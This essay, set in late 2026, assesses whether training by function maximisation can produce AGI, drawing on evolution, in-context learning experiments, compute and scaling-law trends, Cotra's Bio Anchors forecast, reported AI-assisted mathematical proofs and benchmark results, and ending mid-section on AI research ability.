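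The comparison with training is loose, because fitness is not an explicit, fixed objective. Organisms leave different numbers of descendants, and how many they leave depends on what others around them do. Selection can even lower average fitness. *The purpose of adaptation* gives the example of a population in which each individual does better by being selfish. Suppose, for illustration, that a cooperative individual leaves 3 − 2p offspring and a selfish one 3.5 − 2p, where p is the selfish share of the population. Selfish individuals always leave half an offspring more, so they spread, and average fitness, which is 3 − 1.5p, falls from 3 when nobody is selfish to 1.5 when everybody is.

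In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2016) examines two attempts to show that selection maximises fitness in general. He concludes that neither establishes a biologically significant principle, and suggests looking for principles that hold only under stated conditions. This weakens evolution as a precedent for maximising a score that someone has written down. It is still a precedent for blind selection in a changing contest, which machine learning can imitate. AlphaZero, for example, played against itself, so the standard it had to beat kept rising. Lehman and Stanley, who have doubts about fixed targets, could also cite evolution in support of their view.

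The other difficulty is that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) makes this point. Human-level intelligence might arise on one suitable planet in ten, or on one in a trillion. If the universe has enough planets, both hypotheses predict that it arises somewhere, and that anyone asking the question lives on a planet where it did. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so our existence does not favour either hypothesis.

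Philosophers disagree about this way of reasoning. On a rival view, your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, which here would favour the first hypothesis by a factor of 10¹¹. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence in the timing of evolution and in abilities that evolved more than once.

Octopuses, crows and elephants are obvious examples of intelligence on distant branches of the evolutionary tree. Their last common ancestor resembled a flatworm, according to slides by Shulman. Our existence guarantees only that our own branch became intelligent, so intelligence on distant branches is evidence that natural selection produces it fairly easily, at least to the level of these animals. But the step from a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence to ours may be the rare one. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, in which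 case all its descendants benefited from the same luck.

Evolution also had a great deal of time. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that matching the computation behind the whole evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's law. If computing power doubles every two years, a century multiplies it by about 10¹⁵. Engineers need not repeat all of evolution's work, since much of it went into traits such as digestion and immunity, and they can start from text that people have already written. Nobody knows how much of the search this saves. Evolution is therefore good evidence that a blind search can find intelligence, but it gives little reason to expect engineers to find it within ten years.

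### Programs that learn

A search can produce something much more complicated than the score that guided it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and it produced human brains that can make long-term plans, including plans not to have children. Every setting of a neural network's weights is a different program, and if a program that learns or plans scores better than one that doesn't, training may find it.

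In 2022 Shivam Garg, Dimitris Tsipras and two colleagues showed this with transformers in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each training sequence they drew 20 random numbers, which defined a hidden rule: multiply each of 20 inputs by its corresponding number and add up the results. The sequence listed random sets of inputs, each followed by its correct output. The network had to predict each output before seeing it, and the loss was the squared error of its predictions.

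With two inputs instead of 20, a sequence might show that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −2, then leave out the answer for (2, 1). The hidden numbers must be 3 and −2, so the missing answer is 2 × 3 − 2, or 4.

The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on rules it had not been trained on. Its errors were close to those of least squares, the best method for this problem, and nearly vanished after about 20 examples. Memorising the training rules could not explain this result. Training had covered about 32 million rules, but in 20 dimensions even the closest of them to a new rule would typically leave about a fifth of the error of always answering zero. The network had learned a procedure for working out a new rule from examples without further gradient steps. Nobody had programmed this procedure or scored it directly. With other training data, the same approach produced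 networks that learned decision trees and small neural networks from examples.

What a model learns also depends on how varied its training data is. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer trained on only a few such rules treated every new problem as one of them. It learned the general procedure only when it was trained on many different rules, although the loss function was the same in both cases.

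In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) doubt that next-word prediction on internet text leads to reasoning this general. They asked six models to write simple programs in Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands, and gave them its full rules with worked examples. Average accuracy was about 12%. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, copied a five-character string in 95% of cases and printed two-letter words in about two-thirds. But it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time, and the other models never did.

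Newer models still failed when they had to answer in one go. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) set 80 problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but their best score in five unusual languages was about 11%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that large models can learn any task from a few examples, as Garg's network could within its narrow domain.

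Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then let models work through the same problems in a long session where they could run code, see errors and save files. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck.

| Conditions | Source | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, from documentation alone | Sharma and Chopra | 2 |
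| One answer, with three worked examples | Sharma and Chopra | 2 |
| Up to five attempts, with error messages | Sharma and Chopra | 5 |
| Long session, writing Brainfuck directly | Sharma and colleagues | 29 |
| Long session, free to choose a method | Sharma and colleagues | 79 |

In the last case the model mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, though the instructions had not suggested this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the same after a program it had written directly failed, and the generated replacement was 13 times as long and passed every test. Tools alone were not enough, since Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved only 4 problems with them. Written advice to generate the code did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stayed at 12, but a library of helper code raised it to 64.

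Han and colleagues' results no longer describe what a leading model can do when it can experiment, although a sceptic can fairly reply that GPT-5.4 worked around the unfamiliar language by using a very familiar one, and that Brainfuck is rare online but not absent.

Han and colleagues may still be right that next-word prediction rewards shortcuts. To test whether imitation holds back later learning, they trained programs to play Go on a small board. A program that learned from reward alone won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated expert players and then trained on reward. It won 92% when a stricter penalty kept the second program close to the play it had learned by imitation. Han and colleagues accept that both programs could end up playing equally well without the penalty and with unlimited training.

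They want models to learn reasoning from reward at the start, on simple artificial tasks. Others have added a reward to pretraining on ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model reasons before predicting each word and is rewarded if the prediction is right. In *RLP* (2025), the reward is how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the true word. If it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Like novelty search, these proposals only change what the program maximises.

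### What approximation theorems prove

The popular argument for AGI that Landgrebe and Smith criticise relies on the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and others proved around 1989. In a common version, f is any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs, and ε is any margin of error above zero. Then there is a network g, with a single layer of units between its inputs and its output, such that

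|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the range

For example, a network of simple units can approximate x² between 0 and 1 by joining straight line segments. Ten segments of equal width keep the error to at most 0.0025, and more segments reduce it further.

The theorem does not apply outside the range. If the last of the ten lines continues to x = 3, it gives 4.8 instead of the correct 9. The theorem also does not guarantee that the network will be a practical size, since dividing each of 20 inputs into ten parts produces 10²⁰ combinations. And, as Landgrebe and Smith rightly insist, the theorem does not show that training will find the weights.

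Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials have a similar property, and nobody took that as a sign that thinking machines were near. The theorems count only against the claim that no network could represent the necessary function.

### "It only maximises a function"

Any behaviour maximises some function, such as one that scores exactly that behaviour 1 and everything else 0. By this standard, a chess champion, a poet and a thermostat are all maximisers. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this, so they make the stronger claim that ordinary, simple rewards are enough. Saying that a system only maximises a function therefore does not rule out any ability. It describes how engineers found the program without specifying what the program does when it runs, as Garg's network illustrates on a small scale.

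A particular system can still fall short because its score rewards the wrong thing, because its data or surroundings never require an ability, or because there is too little computing power for the search to find a suitable program. A sceptic who relies on the inside view has to show that one of these obstacles will last.

Someone who drops the general objection should raise their forecast only by as much as the objection had lowered it. Raising it further would require evidence about how fast the search is progressing.

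## Whether the earlier decades were a fair test

If even a sound method was unlikely to produce AGI in seventy years, the lack of AGI so far is only weak evidence against function maximisation. The main reason to think success was unlikely is that researchers had very weak computers for most of those years.

### Computers with the power of an insect

To work out how weak earlier computers were, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He started with the retina, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000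 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

From 1960 to 1990, AI programs typically ran on about 1 MIPS, which Moravec calls "barely insect power". At that speed, a computer would need more than three years to do what the brain does in one second. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful over the same period, but AI laboratories grew in number and lost funding, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, the computing power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to transcribe speech and drive vehicles across the country.

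Computer chess avoided the freeze because IBM, Cray and other companies lent it their best machines, and chess programs improved steadily throughout. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. The example of chess supports Moravec's argument, although Deep Blue won mainly by examining 200 million positions a second, not by learning.

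Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, disagreed. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), McCarthy wrote many essays arguing that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, the early decades were a fair test of the ideas people had at the time.

The estimate of the brain's computing power is rough. Moravec put it at 10¹² operations a second in the early 1970s, 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, when he began comparing the retina and brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. Even the lowest figure was a million times the computing power an AI laboratory had.

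All three figures are also for running a mind that has already been trained. A computer powerful enough to run one could still be far too slow to train it, so training compute is a better measure of whether an attempt could have succeeded.

### Training compute since the perceptron

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the training compute of notable systems. The table's figures from 2012 onwards come from Epoch AI, and the earlier ones come from Visual Capitalist.

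| System | Year | Task | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957–58 | Simple shapes | 7 × 10⁵ |
| NetTalk | 1987 | Pronouncing written English | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | Backgammon | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| NPLM | 2003 | Predicting the next word | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Labelling photographs | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | Go | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | General language tasks | 3.1 × 10²³ |
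| GPT-4 | 2023 | General language tasks | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | General language tasks | 5 × 10²⁶ |

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a known compute figure. Developers often keep these figures secret, so the table has no entry for the leading models of 2026.

Training compute used to grow much more slowly. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), it doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020.

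Such growth makes the record of serious attempts much shorter than it looks, because most of the computation took place in the last few years. If training compute grows only fourfold a year and the latest year used 1 unit, the year before used 1/4, the one before that 1/16, and so on, so all the years together add up to 4/3. The last three years account for 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 1.3125 of this, or about 98%.

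These growth rates are for individual models, and the field's total computation may have grown more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the field's total had always grown at that rate, the last three years would still account for 94% of all the computation it has ever used.

A sceptic can object to adding up operations at all. If AGI needs some minimum amount of compute, we learn no more from a thousand training runs below that minimum than from one. The relevant measure is then the number of orders of magnitude researchers have tried, which is closer to Davidson's method of counting trials by growth in compute. Training compute grew by about 21 orders of magnitude from the perceptron to Grok 4. Three years of fourfold annual growth cover only 1.8 of those, and the whole period since AlexNet covers nine.

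By this measure the older decades count for more, because they ruled out the possibility that AGI needed very little compute. They are evidence against the view that a 1970s computer would be enough, but much weaker evidence about training runs of 10²⁷ operations, which nobody could have attempted at the time.

### Old methods on new machines

Several old methods that had disappointed people worked once they had enough computing power. The best-known case comes from ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program makes an error if the right label is not among its five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used other methods.

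AlexNet's main ingredients were old. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained convolutional networks by backpropagation to read handwritten digits in 1989. The Toronto team added 1.2 million labelled photographs, two graphics processors and some newer techniques, such as switching off units at random during training so that the network did not rely too heavily on any one. Training AlexNet took nearly six million times as much compute as training NetTalk, which also learned by backpropagation. Anyone judging neural networks by their record up to 2011 would have expected them to lose.

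Next-word prediction has a similar history. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published NPLM, a neural network trained on this task. GPT-4's pretraining had essentially the same objective and used about 19 billion times the compute. NPLM could not write an essay, but with so little compute it was hardly a test of whether its objective could produce a program that could.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, sees a pattern in such cases. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a more general method does better by using far more computation. Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some teams programmed in facts about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

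Sutton's examples are all problems that computation eventually solved. An essay on household robots, which Brooks still finds disappointing, would have reached a different conclusion. General methods also needed some design. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, an idea about images that people built in.

### A scaling law and its correction

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's loss will change with its size, its data or its training compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that, if size and data are well chosen, the loss follows

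L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, so a loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, about a million. Improvement is therefore steady but expensive, and a method that obeys such a law will look hopeless to anyone who can afford only small experiments.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally. They fitted a new law:

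L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the law gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. DeepMind built Chinchilla to test the new advice, with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Chinchilla did better than Gopher with a quarter of the weights and about the same compute.

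The new law also sets a lower limit of 1.69 on the loss, however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. Under the 2020 formula, the loss would eventually fall to almost zero.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers attribute the errors in the first scaling law to how Kaplan's team ran its experiments. The team used models that were too small, left some of the weights out of its count, and used the same warm-up period for every training run. So small experiments misled even researchers studying scale.

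Neither law gives a loss at which a model becomes generally intelligent, so a sceptic can accept both and still believe that the loss will approach its floor without AGI appearing.

### Naming the amount in advance

An optimist can blame any failure on a lack of compute. If AGI has not appeared at 10²⁷ operations, they can say it needs 10³⁰, and then 10³³. This explanation is testable only if someone says how much compute is enough before anyone reaches that amount.

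Moravec expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second, his estimate for the human brain, before 2030, and he was nearly right about the hardware. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) puts the yearly output of the RTX 3090, a graphics card released in 2020, at 1.1 million petaFLOP. That is about 3.5 × 10¹³ operations a second, a third of his figure. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they match some 15 million brains by Moravec's measure. Sceptics can therefore fairly say that a shortage of computing power to run a mind no longer explains the absence of AGI.

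In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, named amounts for training. Her report, known as *Biological Anchors*, worked in three steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train AGI with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology, and give each a weight.
2. Forecast how fast developers' effective compute will grow. This is their actual compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient training methods.
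3. Find the date when the second figure reaches the first.

One comparison was with the computation a brain performs in a human life. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, about thirty years, that is 10²⁴ operations. Other comparisons were with the computation needed to train a hypothetical network as powerful as the brain on tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years, with longer tasks requiring more training. The most demanding comparison was with the computation performed by every animal brain in evolutionary history.

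GPT-4 used about twenty times as much compute as the human-life comparison allows, and it was not AGI. A sceptic should be able to count this as a failure, but a modest one, because Cotra gave that comparison little weight and put most of the weight on far larger amounts of compute.

Cotra's central date for AGI was in the 2050s. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reviews the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and finds that Cotra was right to expect progress to come from scale, and nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would improve. The serious mistake was expecting training methods to become only about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later put the gain at about 200% a year, a threefold improvement.

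The low figure came mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 70% a year. Cotra lowered that rate because progress on a hard, general problem might be slower. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

The forecast date for AGI depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows each year. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI in Cotra's report at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra and Davidson expected, closing the gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander takes from Epoch AI's data, it takes about 12 years. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. A fuller calculation that Alexander cites, based on Davidson's 2023 version of the model, moves it from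 2043 to 2030.

Alexander is impressed that correcting the growth rates produces a date that now seems reasonable to many people, but this shows only that the date agrees with current opinion, which rests partly on the same trends. Events have tested Cotra's forecast of how fast compute would grow. Nobody can test her estimate of how much compute AGI needs until AGI arrives or developers pass that amount without producing it. At 10.7-fold a year, developers had covered about half of the twelve orders of magnitude by 2026, so on Cotra's assumptions one would not expect AGI yet.

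### Learning from too much text

People become generally intelligent after encountering far fewer words than GPT-4 was trained on. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate by the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. GPT-4 was trained on about 9.75 trillion words, according to Our World in Data, or roughly 100,000 times as many.

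To a sceptic, this suggests that more computing hides the lack of something essential. The comparison is not quite fair, since children also learn from sight, touch and other people's responses, and evolution prepared their brains. GPT-4 also learned about many more subjects than any child. Even so, the difference is large enough to show that current training is far less efficient than learning can be. This inefficiency will matter most where data is scarce.

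The need for data, though, is another reason to discount early failures. No laboratory in 1985 could have collected a trillion words, even if it had had a computer fast enough to process them.

### How much came from new ideas

The transformer is the obvious example of a new idea that mattered. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design for networks that process text. They trained both at a range of sizes and measured how much more compute the LSTM needed to reach the same loss, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a remaining loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much at 2.5. The trend implies about 77 times as much at the scale of training in 2017.

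The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts the advantage at 6.3-fold for a run of 10¹⁵ operations, about what NPLM used. If Bengio's team had invented the transformer in 2003, it would have looked like a useful improvement but not a revolution. Weak computers made good ideas hard to recognise as well as slow to run.

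This makes it hard to divide the credit between ideas and compute. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute used to train them grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Better methods therefore contributed a little under 40% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the gain from known inventions and could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which give larger gains at larger scales. But their experiments used small models, so they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude.

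Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to 69%, and a further tenfold increase would take it to 83%. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Progress in methods mattered more for smaller models. The compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold.

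The 80–90% figure may be too high. Mertens and colleagues report that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, but in Epoch AI's data the two leading models they compare, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, differ in compute only about 260-fold. Their sample also ends just as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were becoming common. Since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older kind. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

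Estimates of how fast methods improve range widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds that algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed, become about 1.6 times as efficient each year.
- Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It includes better data, which Ho thinks may explain most of the gain, and training after the pretraining stage.
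- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly it becomes cheaper to match what an earlier model could do.

If the highest of these is nearest the truth, a sceptic has good reason to say that compute alone did not produce recent progress. The early decades then matter more, because a long wait for a necessary idea is some evidence that such ideas are hard to find. Thirty-one years passed between the 1986 paper that revived backpropagation and the transformer. Someone who thinks AGI needs another idea of that importance could reasonably expect another long wait, though perhaps a shorter one, since researchers can now test ideas at a scale large enough to show their value.

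## How close machine learning has come by December 2026

Besides the past record, the sceptical argument depends on the premise that function maximisation has still not approached human-level intelligence. When Baumann wrote in 2018, the strongest counterexample was a program that played Go. In November 2026, language models helped settle several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, but that same year they failed at research projects that human researchers had completed.

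### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals 0) determine how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. The negative even numbers are zeros, and the hypothesis is that all the other zeros are complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it a day later on four grounds:

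1. The statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every logical step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

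Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 175,187 modules and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

None of this requires anyone to trust Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the core of Lean is a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, so it does not share a language model's weaknesses. A sceptic could point out that this core was not trained by maximising a function. That partly supports Marcus, who wanted to combine neural networks with other tools. But Lean's core cannot find a proof, and Alpöge found this one with a trained network.

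How much of the work Claude did is less clear. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understood the proof yet. Because the two worked together, the result doesn't show that Claude could have proved the hypothesis without an expert to guide it. Still, mathematicians without help like Claude's had failed to prove it for more than 160 years.

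### Polyhedra, sunflowers and matrices

On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Both concern linear programming, which means maximising a formula such as 3x + 2y subject to limits such as x + y ≤ 4. The points that satisfy all the limits form a polyhedron, and if there is a best point, one is normally at a corner. The simplex method looks for such a corner by moving from corner to corner along the edges.

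The first problem is how long such a walk might have to be. The diameter of a polyhedron is the fewest edges that always suffice to get from any corner to any other. It is 2 for a square, which has 4 sides in 2 dimensions, and 3 for a cube, which has 6 faces in 3 dimensions. Both equal n − d, the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, and in 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never larger than this. Francisco Santos found exceptions in 2010, with diameters about 5% above Hirsch's limit. That left a weaker conjecture, that the diameter never exceeds some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d. OpenAI proved this false by constructing polyhedra whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial.

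The second problem is about the number of arithmetic steps needed to solve a linear program. Mathematicians have had efficient methods since the late 1970s, but the known limits on the number of steps rose with the number of digits in the problem's numbers. A factory that recorded its costs to twenty decimal places therefore had a weaker guarantee than one that rounded them to the nearest pound. OpenAI's new algorithm has a limit that depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

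Kalai had organised open online collaborations on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and the sunflower conjecture in 2015, but neither settled its problem (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every pair has exactly the same elements in common, such as {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. The conjecture limits how many sets of a given size a collection can have without containing a sunflower. OpenAI proved it on the same day.

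Other results came within days. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved a 1979 conjecture that certain formulas cannot be computed efficiently. OpenAI also found the exact exponent for multiplying square matrices, 2.25. With the best possible method, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 2^2.25, or 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in school. Several of the new results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors.

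These results refute Erden's argument that a model trained on human data could not extend human knowledge. They are weaker evidence of how reliable the models are. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the proof took or how far people steered the model. A list of solved problems also leaves out the attempts that failed. Such work can be expensive too. ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel on part of another famous problem in September.

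The practical benefits vary too. Huiberts expects little benefit from the Hirsch result, because the smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and real simplex programs use tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover.

### Puzzles the models had not seen

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns something new. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids, each with a changed version, and has to make the same change to another grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humanity's Last Exam is a more conventional test, with expert-level questions from many subjects.

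| Test and conditions | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, commercial models | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest entries without internet access | 24.03% (winner in 2025) | 91.25% (winner in 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
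| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (best model, early 2025) | 74.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, November 2026) |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 contest. The winning team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says that the team's system ran on open-source AI and worked out each rule from a few examples. This partly answers Marcus's complaint that deep learning needs huge numbers of examples.

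The two ARC-AGI-3 setups differ in what the model retains as it works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The model was the same, so the difference of about 37 points came from how the setups handle memory. The adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning between moves, but it also gives OpenAI's models help that no model gets in the standard setup.

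GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize also found that it wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. A network trained by maximising functions thus built a model of an unfamiliar game and used it to plan, contrary to Darwiche and Pearl's complaint that networks fit functions instead of building models.

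But these games are small and self-contained. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it makes a harder test whenever models master the last one. A perfect score therefore means that machines have closed one known gap with people, but others may remain.

### How far to trust the scores

Landgrebe and Smith think that benchmark scores give a false picture of progress. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 of the problems and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected correct programs.

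OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect more faulty tests, so that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems and gives little evidence about the rest. A test that rejects correct answers also makes a model look worse than it is.

Contamination is a better reason to distrust the scores, because it raises them. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers appear in the training data. OpenAI found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith accept that these scores are lower than the older ones partly because the new problems are longer and harder.

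Developers can also choose which results to publish. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and released the score of the best. If ten versions are equally good but chance scatters their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points above their true level.

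Neither problem explains the new proofs. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and picking the best of many attempts cannot make an invalid proof pass a proof checker. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics belongs to what they call logic systems, which explicit equations describe, and that their argument concerns complex systems such as human conversation. That would protect their theory, but they also attribute high benchmark scores to overlap between the training data and the test. Overlap cannot be the full explanation if models succeed where there is no answer to copy.

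They also concede in a footnote that language models are very effective in software engineering if someone carefully reviews the output. So how much checking the work needs may be the more important question.

### Models that do AI research

Research on AI is a demanding test of general ability, and three studies from 2026 disagree about how well models do it.

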